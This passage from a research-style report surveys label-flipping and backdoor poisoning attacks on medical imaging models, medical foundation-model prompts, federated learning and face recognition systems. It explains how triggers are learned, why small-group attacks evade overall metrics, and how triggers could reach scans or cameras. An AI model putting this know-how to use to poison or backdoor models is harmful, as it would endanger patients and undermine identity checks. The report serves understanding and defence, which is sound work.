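The measured effect of the attack also depends on which error rate is used. The paper reports the false omission rate, the share of patients the model classifies as healthy who have pneumonia. When the attack targeted patients aged 60 to 80, ν for this rate was 2.06 on the RSNA images but −1.83 on CheXpert, although ν for the false negative rate was positive on both. The false omission rate depends on how common pneumonia is in each group, which varies between hospitals.

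### Is the attack undetectable?

The paper's title calls the attack undetectable. That is true of an overall score if the group is small. The overall false negative rate is

w × (rate in the group) + (1 − w) × (rate in everyone else)

where w is the group's share of the patients with pneumonia. Take 2,000 such patients, 100 of them in the targeted group, and a model that misses 15% of both the group and everyone else, or 300 people. After the attack it misses 60 of the 100 instead of 15. The group's rate has risen from 15% to 60%, but the total has gone from 300 to 345, and the overall rate from 15% to 17.25%. If the test also includes 8,000 healthy patients, accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

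Attacks on small groups are hard to notice in other fields too. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) made a classifier fail on trucks by relabelling truck recordings as cars in a set of about 9,600 traffic sounds. This changed fewer than 0.5% of the training labels.

The same damage to a large group would show up in the overall rate. Women supplied 44% of the RSNA training images. If they also supplied 44% of the pneumonia cases, the same rise from 15% to 60% would take the overall rate to 34.8%. But Kulkarni and colleagues report no significant change in overall performance with 75% of women's labels flipped. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because they had only five models per flip rate. They also chose a new threshold for each model, and a lower threshold may have made up for some of the lost detections while causing more false alarms.

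The AUC may not reveal the attack even when it is calculated for the targeted group alone. If the group's pneumonia scores all shrink by the same factor, for example from 0.9 to 0.3, patients with pneumonia may still score higher than healthy patients. The AUC depends only on this order, so it barely changes, but the model misses every patient with pneumonia whose score has dropped below the threshold. The results for the youngest group fit this explanation. With 75% of the labels flipped, the group's false negative rate had changed significantly but its AUC had not.

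Measuring the targeted group's false negative rate on correct labels exposes the attack, and the researchers measured the damage this way. *Adversarial Bias* (2025), which describes poisoning meant to make models unfair, likewise says that its attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the attacked group.

Comparing a group's results with the average can miss the effect of changed labels. In the RSNA experiment, when half of the youngest group's pneumonia labels were wrong, its false negative rate was still about 4 percentage points below the overall rate. With three-quarters wrong, it was about 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant. A check that looked only for groups with worse-than-average results would have passed the model trained with half of those labels wrong. If the group has enough patients, comparing its results with its earlier ones, or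 with those from a model trained on labels from another source, would be more likely to show the change.

The tester also needs to know which patients belong to the group. Of the five public X-ray sets that Yang and colleagues used, three include no information on race. A tester could not use those three to check directly for an attack on Black patients, although a network can often infer race from the image.

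### How much random error a model tolerates

In theory, a network can tolerate many label errors if they are scattered at random. If a share η of all labels is wrong, in both directions and in every group, the best score is 1 − η for a clear pneumonia and η for a clearly healthy patient. The first stays above 0.5 and the second below it until half the labels are wrong. The network loses this tolerance when the errors are concentrated in one group. Flipping 1% of all labels can erase every pneumonia label in a small group, whereas the same number of flips spread at random would leave about 99% of that group's pneumonia labels correct.

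Real networks fall short of the theory because they can memorise individual wrong labels. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained a standard network on tissue slides with 50% random label noise. Its accuracy on clean test images peaked at 93.8% during training but fell to 52.3% by the last few passes through the data. At the same noise level, peak accuracy was only 76.6% when the errors depended on the content of the images, so that a slide was more likely to get the label of something it resembled.

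Developers can limit memorisation by stopping training when results on the validation images get worse. This worked fairly well for Ma and colleagues at 50% random label noise, even though the validation labels were noisy too. It offers little protection against targeted label flips if the validation set contains them too, because learning the attacker's rule then improves the validation score.

In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped between 0 and 32% of the training labels in three chest X-ray sets of equal size. One set came from two South Korean hospitals, where a radiologist had confirmed each label against a CT scan. On this set, the AUC fell significantly, by about 0.1, once 2% of the labels were flipped. On the other two, sampled from CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, it did not fall significantly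 even at 16%.

The researchers attribute this to errors already in the public labels, not to robustness in the network. When an experienced radiologist read 200 X-rays from each public set twice, the readings matched the labels 65 to 68% of the time for ChestX-ray14 and 77 to 81% for CheXpert. A few more errors make little difference to labels of that quality. The public test labels presumably contained similar errors, which would also make any drop harder to detect. The 2% figure also calls for caution because Jang and colleagues trained each network for only 20 passes and did not repeat the runs. In addition, the AUC on the Korean set was slightly better with 32% of the labels wrong than with 16%.

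Untargeted label flipping tends to be easy to detect when it does serious harm. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered a simple linear model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, which any ordinary test would show. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore has good reason to flip labels for only one group of patients.

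### Telling an attack from ordinary bias

Jones and colleagues changed a quarter of one group's disease labels to "healthy" to imitate doctors underdiagnosing some patients. Kulkarni and colleagues made the same kind of change but described it as an attack.

Ordinary labelling can produce such a pattern. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of software that extracts labels from radiology reports and handles one language better than another, so patients whose reports are in the second language get worse labels. They add that even a perfect model would reproduce this bias. Jang and colleagues point to the phrase "no interval change", which a radiologist writes when an X-ray looks the same as the last one. Software can turn this into "no finding" even if the patient was ill both times. This error also labels ill patients as healthy,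 and it probably affects people who have many X-rays most often.

A large gap between groups is poor evidence of tampering, because a model with no known attacker can also have one. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from X-rays and their reports without separate disease labels. In a Spanish dataset, its false negative rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points on 45 of 48 findings. On a smaller American test set, its gaps between groups were also larger than those of three radiologists.

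The mislabelled images may offer a better clue. Honest disagreement concentrates on borderline cases, as Epa, Epa and colleagues (2026) note of tissue slides and skin images in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits*. Kulkarni and colleagues flipped labels at random within a group, which affects obvious pneumonias as often as doubtful ones. If radiologists reread a group's "no finding" X-rays and found many unmistakable pneumonias, honest disagreement would be an unlikely explanation, though faulty software would still be plausible.

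A second, independent set of labels helps a developer find and correct wrong labels without knowing what caused them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* studied how to choose which images experts should recheck, using about 26,600 chest X-rays with several sets of labels for pneumonia-like opacities. A developer would need a record of edits to find out whether someone had changed a label on purpose.

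## Hidden triggers in X-ray and other medical image models

A backdoor affects only images that contain the trigger, whereas flipped labels affect every patient in the targeted group, so a careful test on that group can expose them. Researchers have planted backdoors in models for chest X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, often with attack success rates above 95%. In these experiments, the researchers themselves added the trigger to the test images, which could be an attacker's hardest step in a hospital.

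### How a network learns a trigger

A simplified pneumonia model shows why the attack works. Let s measure how strongly an X-ray shows signs of pneumonia, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The model's score is

p = σ(as + bt + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training sets a, b and c. With binary cross-entropy, the slope of the total loss with respect to b is a sum over the training images:

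Σ (p − y) t

Clean images have t = 0 and add nothing to this sum, so only the poisoned images can change b. If the attacker has relabelled triggered pneumonias as normal (y = 0), every poisoned image adds a positive amount, and training lowers b until those images score close to 0. Suppose a clear pneumonia has as + c = 3, which gives a score of 0.95. With b = −6, the trigger lowers the total to −3 and the score to 0.05. Without the trigger, t = 0, so b has no effect and the score stays at 0.95.

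Training could also lower the scores of the poisoned images by reducing a or c, but the model would then miss pneumonia in clean images. Clean pneumonia images usually far outnumber the poisoned ones, so the model learns the trigger as a shortcut instead.

A real network first has to find the trigger among the pixels, but this is often easier than finding pneumonia. Pneumonia varies in position, size and density, and can look like other conditions. A digital trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label, so it predicts the attacker's label more reliably than the anatomy does. The shortcut is weaker if the pattern also appears in clean images, as a common positioning marker would. Those images have t = 1 and correct labels, and the pneumonia cases among them push b back up.

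### Experiments on X-rays, skin photographs and CT scans

In an early study, *Explainability Matters* (2020), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues attacked a network that checks chest X-rays for several diseases at once. They assumed an attacker who could change the training images but had no role in the training, like many people who handle images in a hospital. With a 3 × 3 pixel trigger, the AUC reached 1.00 on triggered images and 0.85 on clean ones, though these figures do not measure how often the attack would succeed at a clinical threshold. They also found that explanation maps, which highlight the pixels behind an answer, could reveal a trigger confined to one spot.

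Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They downloaded the finished model and trained it further on 6,978 X-rays, of which 698 had a small bright square in one corner and a label chosen by the attacker. The trigger almost always worked, but the attack was not well hidden, because accuracy on clean X-rays was well below the figure published for COVID-Net. This was partly because the backdoored models mistook some COVID-19 images for other pneumonia.

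A doctor might notice a bright square used as a trigger, so *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) spreads the trigger faintly over the whole image. An image can be broken down into waves of different lengths, and FIBA mixes in some of the wave strengths of an unrelated picture while leaving the shapes in the medical image where they were. The researchers tested it on 25,331 skin photographs with eight possible diagnoses, and chose actinic keratosis as the diagnosis the attacker wanted the model to give. A plain white square succeeded slightly more often, in 99.85% of cases, so FIBA's advantage was that its trigger would be harder for people to see.

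Feng and colleagues designed FIBA to work on other tasks too. They poisoned 30% of the kidney CT training data for a segmentation model, which outlines organs and tumours, so that it would mark tumour as healthy kidney. *StealthMark* (2026), which uses a backdoor to prove who owns a segmentation model, cites separate work that found such models highly vulnerable.

At MICCAI 2024, a medical imaging conference, Yang, Chen and colleagues presented *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, which describes an attack that adds the trigger to a scan's raw measurements rather than to the finished picture. A CT scanner measures how X-rays pass through the body from many angles, and a program then computes a picture from the measurements. A pattern added to the measurements can leave noise and streaks in the picture. An ordinary patch worked as a trigger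 but damaged the picture badly, lowering its similarity to the original to 0.62, where 1 means identical. The team's trigger kept the similarity at 0.98.

| Study | Task | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuo and Takemoto | COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal on X-rays | 10% | 99.3–100% | 78.7–88.7% | 94.3% (as published) |
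| Feng and colleagues | Eight skin diagnoses | 10% | 99.53% | 85.43% | 86.15% |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | COVID-19 or normal on CT | Not stated | 98.38% | 99.18% | 99.83% |

The CT figures look better than they would in practice. The scans came from 160 people at one imaging centre in Iran, and the researchers randomly split the images rather than the patients. A CT scan consists of many similar slices, so slices from one patient could end up in both the training and test sets. The attack was also a computer simulation on public data.

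More recent attacks target models that write text. *BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that writes descriptions of X-rays. When the trigger was present, the model added a recommendation for a medicine chosen by the attacker. This worked in 98% of tests, but there were only 50 test images. The model also recommended the medicine for one X-ray without the trigger, which the paper attributes to the trigger being hard to distinguish from the background of an X-ray. A false activation like this could reveal the attack.

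### Backdoors in pretrained models

A hospital that adapts another developer's model may inherit a backdoor without handling a poisoned image. Matsuo and Takemoto tested this by training their backdoored COVID-Net models for another 20 passes on 6,980 clean X-rays, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy on clean images rose to between 90.7% and 96.0%, but the models still assigned the attacker's label to between 60.0% and 80.7% of images containing the trigger.

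Those success rates include the third of the test images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. A perfect model that ignored the trigger would therefore show a 33% success rate. If the models classified that third correctly, the trigger worked on about 40 to 71% of the other images. A second kind of backdoor, meant to cause any wrong answer instead of a particular one, practically disappeared. The model got 11.3% of triggered images wrong, no more than its error rate on clean ones.

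Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a general-purpose image model, then trained the model to stop responding to the trigger. When a user later fine-tuned it on clean images, the response came back. On satellite photographs, the trigger worked in 0.01% of cases before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. A buyer who tested the model before fine-tuning it would probably not find the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger. The researchers think the backdoor survives because the attacker trains it together with the user's future task, so that both depend on the same features.

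Their only medical test used Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, with "no tumor" as the attacker's target label. The user fine-tuned the model on images from three hospitals, and the researchers tested it on images from a fourth. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the attack success rate was 91.9%, but this includes tumor-free images that the model would have called "no tumor" anyway. The trigger changed the model's answer from "tumor" to "no tumor" in 71.8% of the tumor images for ResNet-50 and 40.5% for DINOv2, a newer model.

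The attacker has to guess the user's task and collect similar images in advance. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers worked on only 0.04% of images when the user fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits. Jin and colleagues mention pneumonia detection as a possible target but did not test the attack on X-rays.

### Poisoned prompts for medical foundation models

Some medical foundation models learn from pairs of images and text. Such a model converts an X-ray and phrases such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia" into lists of numbers, then picks the diagnosis whose phrase has the list closest to the X-ray's. In prompt learning, a developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a few numbers that replace the words around the diagnosis. The resulting prompt is small and easy to share.

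Hanif and colleagues showed in 2024, with an attack they called BAPLe, that a prompt can carry a backdoor. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four foundation models and tried to repair the poisoned prompts. They write that a poisoned prompt could reach a hospital through a company that trains it as a service or through a public site such as Hugging Face. In both cases the attacker controls the training as well as the data, and is therefore stronger than the insider that Nwadike and colleagues assumed.

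The researchers trained each prompt on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them. The trigger combined faint noise with a small patch in the corner of the image. For the repair, they trained a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushed it away from the suspect one. The table gives their results on chest X-rays.

| Model and X-ray set | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after repair |
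|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% | 42.5% |

The attack was well hidden in five of the six cases. In the sixth, MedCLIP on MIMIC, clean accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, which an ordinary test could detect. The repair helped in every case but often left much of the backdoor in place. Some of the attacks counted as successful after the repair may be ordinary mistakes, since a model that gets a third of its X-rays wrong will sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance. On tissue slides, the attack's success rate was 82.0 to 98.2% before the repair and 21.2 to 66.6% after it.

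A poisoned prompt can also work in a model it was not made for. Khan and colleagues moved prompts and triggers from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP without changing them, and the success rate stayed within 10 percentage points of that of an attack made for BioMedCLIP. The backdoor became much weaker when they moved prompts and triggers from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. A hospital therefore can't assume that a shared prompt is safe just because the prompt was made for a different foundation model.

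### One poisoned hospital in federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains the shared model on its own images and sends the changes in the parameters, called an update, to a central server. The standard method, federated averaging, gives each hospital a weight equal to its share of the images:

new model = old model + Σ pᵢ Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the update from hospital i and pᵢ is its share.

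Take four hospitals of equal size and the parameter b from the simplified model above, which starts at 0. One hospital has poisoned images and trains until b = −6. The other three have no images with the trigger, so their training leaves b unchanged. The four updates are −6, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is −1.5. In the next round the poisoned hospital again trains b down to −6, an update of −4.5, and the shared value falls to about −2.6. After T rounds it is

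b = −6 [1 − (1 − p)^T]

where p is the poisoned hospital's share. After three rounds b is about −3.5, and a clear pneumonia with the trigger scores 0.38 instead of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, all four hospitals now have a model that misses it. A hospital with only 1.9% of the images would need 37 rounds to do the same.

The other hospitals never see a triggered image, so in this example nothing in their data reverses the change to b. In a real network, their training changes many parameters at once and may weaken the backdoor, as clean fine-tuning did with COVID-Net. *FAROS* (2026), a study of federated learning in general, assumes that the attacker cannot see other participants' data or interfere with the server, and the attacker in this example does not need to do either.

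Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. For example, the median of −6, 0, 0 and 0 is 0, which removes the backdoor. But many servers give larger hospitals more weight. If one hospital has more than half the images, the weighted median is that hospital's value, so a backdoor in its update enters the shared model in full.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight ways of combining updates on three medical datasets. The only image dataset contains 18,597 training photographs of skin lesions from six centres, with 53.4% from the largest centre. When that centre turns malicious, the others lose its honest data and also suffer the attack. Malkani separated the two effects by also training models without that centre.

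The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across diagnoses, with changes given in percentage points. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and centred clipping limits how far any one update can shift the result.

| Rule | All centres honest | Change from losing the largest centre's data | Further change from its attack |
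|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 49.6% | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Average, weighted by size | 54.8% | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3% | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by size | 48.9% | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 48.8% | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 49.4% | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by size | 54.6% | −15.6 | −16.1 |

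The weighted median did worst under attack and left the model little better than guessing. Centred clipping with equal weights protected the model well and reduced its performance almost not at all compared with an equal-weight average. However, it scored about 5 points lower than an average weighted by size, which a hospital group might find hard to accept if it trusts its members.

Some well-known robust rules do not work in small groups. With one attacker, Krum needs at least five hospitals and Bulyan at least seven, but the real federations in the benchmark Malkani used have between two and six. A robust rule can also do more harm than plain averaging. In one attack on heart disease records, the attacker sent updates that fell within the normal spread of those from honest hospitals. Plain averaging diluted the attack, but under the median, accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell by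 9.5 points.

Malkani's attackers tried to make the model worse in general and did not plant backdoors. The same is true of the attacks in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022), which tested a rule that suppresses outlying updates. On CheXpert chest X-rays and skin photographs, the rule resisted a variety of attacks better than other rules did. A backdoor might be harder to filter out, because the poisoned hospital also trains on the ordinary task and its update may look much like an honest hospital's.

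### Getting a trigger into a patient's scan

A physical trigger would need no computer access. An accomplice could place a metal marker on a patient's clothing before an X-ray, or draw an ink mark beside a mole. But the trigger's position, angle and brightness would vary from one image to the next, and the technologist might remove it. None of the medical experiments described here used a physical object.

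If the trigger were a faint artefact from one scanner, the attacker would not need to add it to images at the time of the attack. However, every image from that scanner would carry it, including any the hospital used to test the model. Correctly labelled training images from the scanner would also make the model less likely to associate the artefact with the attacker's chosen label, unless the attacker had changed most of their labels. Changing that many would be closer to label flipping for one scanner's patients than to a hidden backdoor.

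The attacker's remaining options are to change the image file or the scanner's measurements. Yang, Chen and colleagues assume a hacker who breaks into the scanner or intercepts the data on its way to the computer that reconstructs the picture. An intruder in the archive, or an insider who manages the connection between the archive and the AI system, could do something similar. If such a person changed only the copy sent to the model, the radiologist would still see the original, and comparing the two copies would expose the change.

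The trigger also has to still work after the software processes the image. Matsuo and Takemoto put a 5 × 5 pixel square on X-rays 480 pixels wide. The same square on an X-ray 2,400 pixels wide would shrink to a single pixel when the software reduced the image to 480 pixels wide. Compression can weaken a trigger too. In Khan and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, heavy JPEG compression cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 46–55% for MedCLIP, but only to 79–88% for BioMedCLIP.

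Someone who can alter a patient's scan may not need a backdoor. In earlier work, Matsuo and Takemoto's group made COVID-Net fail on most images by adding one fixed pattern to them, without interfering with its training. This attack, a form of evasion, was easier because the model was public. A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who can't study the finished model, or who wants one pattern to keep working after the developer retrains the model.

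A hidden trigger could also be used by someone who supplies the images legitimately. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that algorithms influence the approval of insurance claims in the United States. In a hypothetical attack, a clinic that sends its own scans to an insurer's model could add a trigger to them without breaking into any computer system, although it would first need a way to poison the model.

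### How far the experiments apply to clinical systems

The basic mechanism probably carries over to clinical models. The calculation for b does not depend on image size, and researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of network and medical image. Matsuo and Takemoto also believe the weakness is general rather than specific to COVID-Net.

The success rates are less likely to carry over. Tamang's X-rays were very small, so a trigger of a few pixels took up much more of the image than it would in a full-size scan. Matsuo and Takemoto tested on 150 images. Several of the foundation models that Khan and colleagues attacked were right about 60% of the time or less even with unpoisoned prompts, so a hospital would be unlikely to use them. The same trigger can also work much better on one model than on another. Among the attacks that Khan and colleagues compare with BAPLe, a plain patch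 worked in 28 to 51% of cases on the X-rays given to MedCLIP and in 94 to 100% on those given to BioMedCLIP.

Most of the experiments also took their training and test images from the same collection. A hospital's scans differ from a developer's in equipment, settings and patients, which could weaken the response to a trigger. Jin and colleagues did test on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the fine-tuning images, and the backdoor still worked on 71.8% of tumour images with ResNet-50. They did only five runs, though, and the 95% confidence interval was about 12 percentage points either way.

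## Hidden triggers in face recognition models

In face recognition, an attacker can carry the trigger in front of the camera instead of breaking into a scanner or an image file. Researchers first planted such backdoors in models that choose from a fixed list of people, and the attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attacks on modern systems, which compare embeddings, have had more mixed results. All of these experiments took place in laboratories.

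### Early attacks on fixed lists of people

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked a model that learned to name 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the existing data and could only add images. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto the faces of random people and labelled all of them with one target person's name. With 57 of these images in the training set, the model gave the target's name to more than 90% of faces with the sunglasses. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, close to the unpoisoned model's 97.8%.

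Those 57 images made up about 0.01% of the data, but they were all labeled as the same person. The average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so anyone who looked through the target's images would have found the sunglasses in roughly one out of ten.

The team then tried real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, once in reading glasses and once in sunglasses. For each test they held back one friend and poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four, plus digitally edited images. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images made the model mistake two of the friends for the target in every photograph. For the other three, even 200 did not bring the success rate to 100%. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned images, the attack had a success rate of at least 20% for each friend, which can mean a single photograph because there were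 only five test photographs per person.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested real objects on a larger scale in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, and most of the photographs showed one of seven objects worn on the face or ears. They then poisoned 25% of the training data by putting a single volunteer's name on photographs that showed one of the objects. The table shows the attack success rate for three networks.

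| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo (two designs, same result) | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

An unpoisoned model scores about 10% on this measure, because one test photograph in ten really does show the target.

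Earrings were the exception. The 85% for DenseNet looks better than it is, because that model also got more than a third of ordinary photographs wrong. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position at the edges of the face, where the networks responded much less than they did to features in the middle. If a network barely responds to the earrings, the poisoned photographs are in effect ordinary photographs labelled with the wrong name. The attack then becomes label flipping, which would explain why it damaged accuracy on clean photographs.

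The attacks achieved these success rates under favourable conditions. The attacker controlled 15 to 25% of the training data, and the volunteers who wore an object in the test had also worn it in the training photographs. Chen and colleagues avoided the second advantage by using one person only for testing.

### Why a match is harder than a name

In both experiments, the model labeled each face as the person whose direction in its final layer was closest to the face's embedding, so two faces could get the same label without having similar embeddings. For example, if the embeddings of two triggered faces are each 60° from the target's direction and 90° from everyone else's, the model labels both as the target, even though the two embeddings may be as much as 120° apart.

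A system that compares two faces by their embeddings uses only the angle between the embeddings. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, it accepts a pair if the angle is 60° or less. It would reject a pair 120° apart, so a backdoor that always works when the model chooses from a fixed list of identities may produce no match at all in such a system.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a network already trained by others, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data, so the whole backdoor was in that layer. With 230 poisoned images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor 93% of the time. The embeddings were identical to those of the unpoisoned network, so removing the last layer to compare faces would also remove the backdoor.

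A backdoor in a modern system therefore has to change the feature extractor itself. Leaving out the margin, the usual training loss for a face with label t is

−log [ exp(s cos φₜ) / Σⱼ exp(s cos φⱼ) ]

where φⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the direction for person j, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If the attacker gives every triggered face the label t, the loss falls as φₜ shrinks, whoever the face belongs to. Large margin losses make the condition stricter. ArcFace, for example, adds a fixed angle to φₜ, so an embedding must come closer to its direction before the loss becomes small. The extra margin packs triggered faces more tightly together.

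If training brings every triggered face within an angle θ of direction t, any two of them are at most 2θ apart, so their cosine similarity is at least cos 2θ. With θ = 20°, this minimum is 0.77, well above a threshold of 0.5. Removing the final layer removes t, but the extractor still maps triggered faces to the same region. It can also do this for people who were not in the training data, if it has learned to respond to the trigger regardless of the face.

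### Backdoors in the feature extractor

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that the older attacks fail when a system compares people who were not in its training data. The supplement (Voth, 2025) covers four well-known face recognition models trained on poisoned lists of 5 to 100 people, with digital sunglasses as the trigger. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the models rejected between 43% and 98% of pairs of ordinary photographs showing the same person. An unpoisoned extractor trained by Le Roux and colleagues rejected 7.3% at the same false match rate, though on different photographs. The trigger also worked poorly, as the models failed to link triggered faces to the target in 22% to 97% of comparisons.

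The short lists may have caused more of this failure than the attack did. Training a model to tell only 100 people apart does little to make it learn features that separate strangers, and errors on ordinary photographs mostly fell as the lists grew. With a hat as the trigger, one ArcFace model trained on 25 people linked triggered faces to the target in about 90% of comparisons, but it also rejected 67% of ordinary pairs showing the same person, which made it too inaccurate to use.

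Voth and colleagues solved the problem with a new loss function, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One part keeps the model's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and another trains the model to respond to the trigger. The attacker has to control the training, as a dishonest model supplier would, so someone who can only add photographs to a dataset could not use this method.

Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. They trained extractors with five architectures on MS1MV2, a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M, then trained each one further on data in which 5% of the images contained a trigger and were labeled as one chosen person. Afterwards, triggered faces of different people matched in practically 100% of comparisons on all seven test sets. Results on ordinary faces stayed close to those of the unpoisoned extractors.

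MS1MV2 has 5.8 million images, so poisoning 5% of it puts about 290,000 photographs under a single name, when the average is fewer than 70 per person. A developer who counted the photographs for each name would notice this immediately, but the attack also worked at far lower rates.

The clean-label version's success depended heavily on the trigger. On MobileFaceNet, a small extractor designed for phones, a large mask pattern worked in 100% of comparisons. A faint wave pattern over the whole face worked in 25 to 62%, depending on the test set, and a small patch worked in at most 3.5%.

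In a doctoral thesis, Unnervik (2024) noted that researchers had done little or no work on detecting backdoors in open-set models.

### From one model to a whole system

To see how often a backdoor works in a whole system, Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 pipelines. They tested 15 attack scenarios, and in each they attacked only one of the three models. They measured the outcome with a survival rate:

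survival rate = (share of triggered faces detected) × (share of those accepted as live) × (share of the remaining pairs that match)

In the pipeline they describe in most detail, the detector is MobileNetV1, the liveness check is AENet and the extractor is MobileFaceNet. They poisoned the extractor, changed the labels and used the wave pattern as the trigger. The detector found 94.2% of the triggered faces, the liveness check accepted 79.4% of those, and 95.3% of the pairs that were left matched:

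0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953 ≈ 0.713

The attack therefore survived 71.3% of the time. A small patch survived only 19.8% of the time, although it had worked in 100% of comparisons on the extractor alone. The detector found almost all the faces and the extractor matched 97.8% of the pairs that reached it, but the liveness check accepted only 20.5% of the faces.

The formula includes detection and liveness only once, although a match involves two people. It fits an attack in which the accomplice has already enrolled and the second person makes one attempt. If the accomplice must also pass these checks in one attempt during enrolment, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed is about 53% for the wave pattern and 4% for the patch.

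The wave pattern's result is also due in large part to the pattern itself. When the researchers poisoned only the liveness check, the unpoisoned MobileFaceNet still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people whose faces carried the wave. The pattern probably hides much of what distinguishes one face from another, so poisoning the extractor added little. Poisoning made more difference to ResNet50, raising the share of matches from about 65% to 96%. A wave over the whole face would also be hard to wear in person, although it is easy to add to an image file.

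The backdoor clearly caused the matches with the small patch, because the unpoisoned MobileFaceNet matched only 2.9% of such pairs. That is still a high false match rate, nearly 30 times one in 1,000, which suggests that the researchers used a lenient threshold. Fewer attacks would presumably succeed against a bank with a stricter one.

A small extra test included a model that rejects poor-quality photographs before the liveness check. The wave pattern's survival rate was then 29.8%. The patch's was 51.3%, which is higher than its rate without the quality check. Adding a filter can't let more of the same faces through, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, and it is unclear how much protection a quality check gives.

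### Poisoned detectors and liveness checks

The detector is sometimes a better target for an attacker than the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in detectors. The first made the detector report a printed pattern as a face. Two people who present the same pattern then match because the extractor receives nearly the same image from both. The second made the detector misplace the eyes and mouth, so the alignment step rotated the face by about 30°. Extractors had not been trained on faces rotated this way and often placed them close together.

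The poisoning attack on the liveness checks added a trigger to spoof images, such as photographs of printed faces, and changed their labels from "spoof" to "live". The table compares the attack's success rate on a poisoned model alone with its survival rate in the MobileNetV1, AENet and MobileFaceNet pipeline. It also gives the lowest and highest survival rates across all 20 pipelines.

| Poisoned model | Trigger | Success on the model alone | Survival in the main pipeline | Range over 20 pipelines |
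|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, reports a false face | Wave | 92.8% | 71.8% | 68.3–84.1% |
| Detector, misplaces eyes and mouth | Wave | 92.4% | 93.4% | 0.7–93.9% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 100% | 82.5% | 18.5–91.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.2–8.8% |
| Extractor | Wave | 100% | 71.3% | 34.8–78.3% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 100% | 19.8% | 17.7–20.8% |

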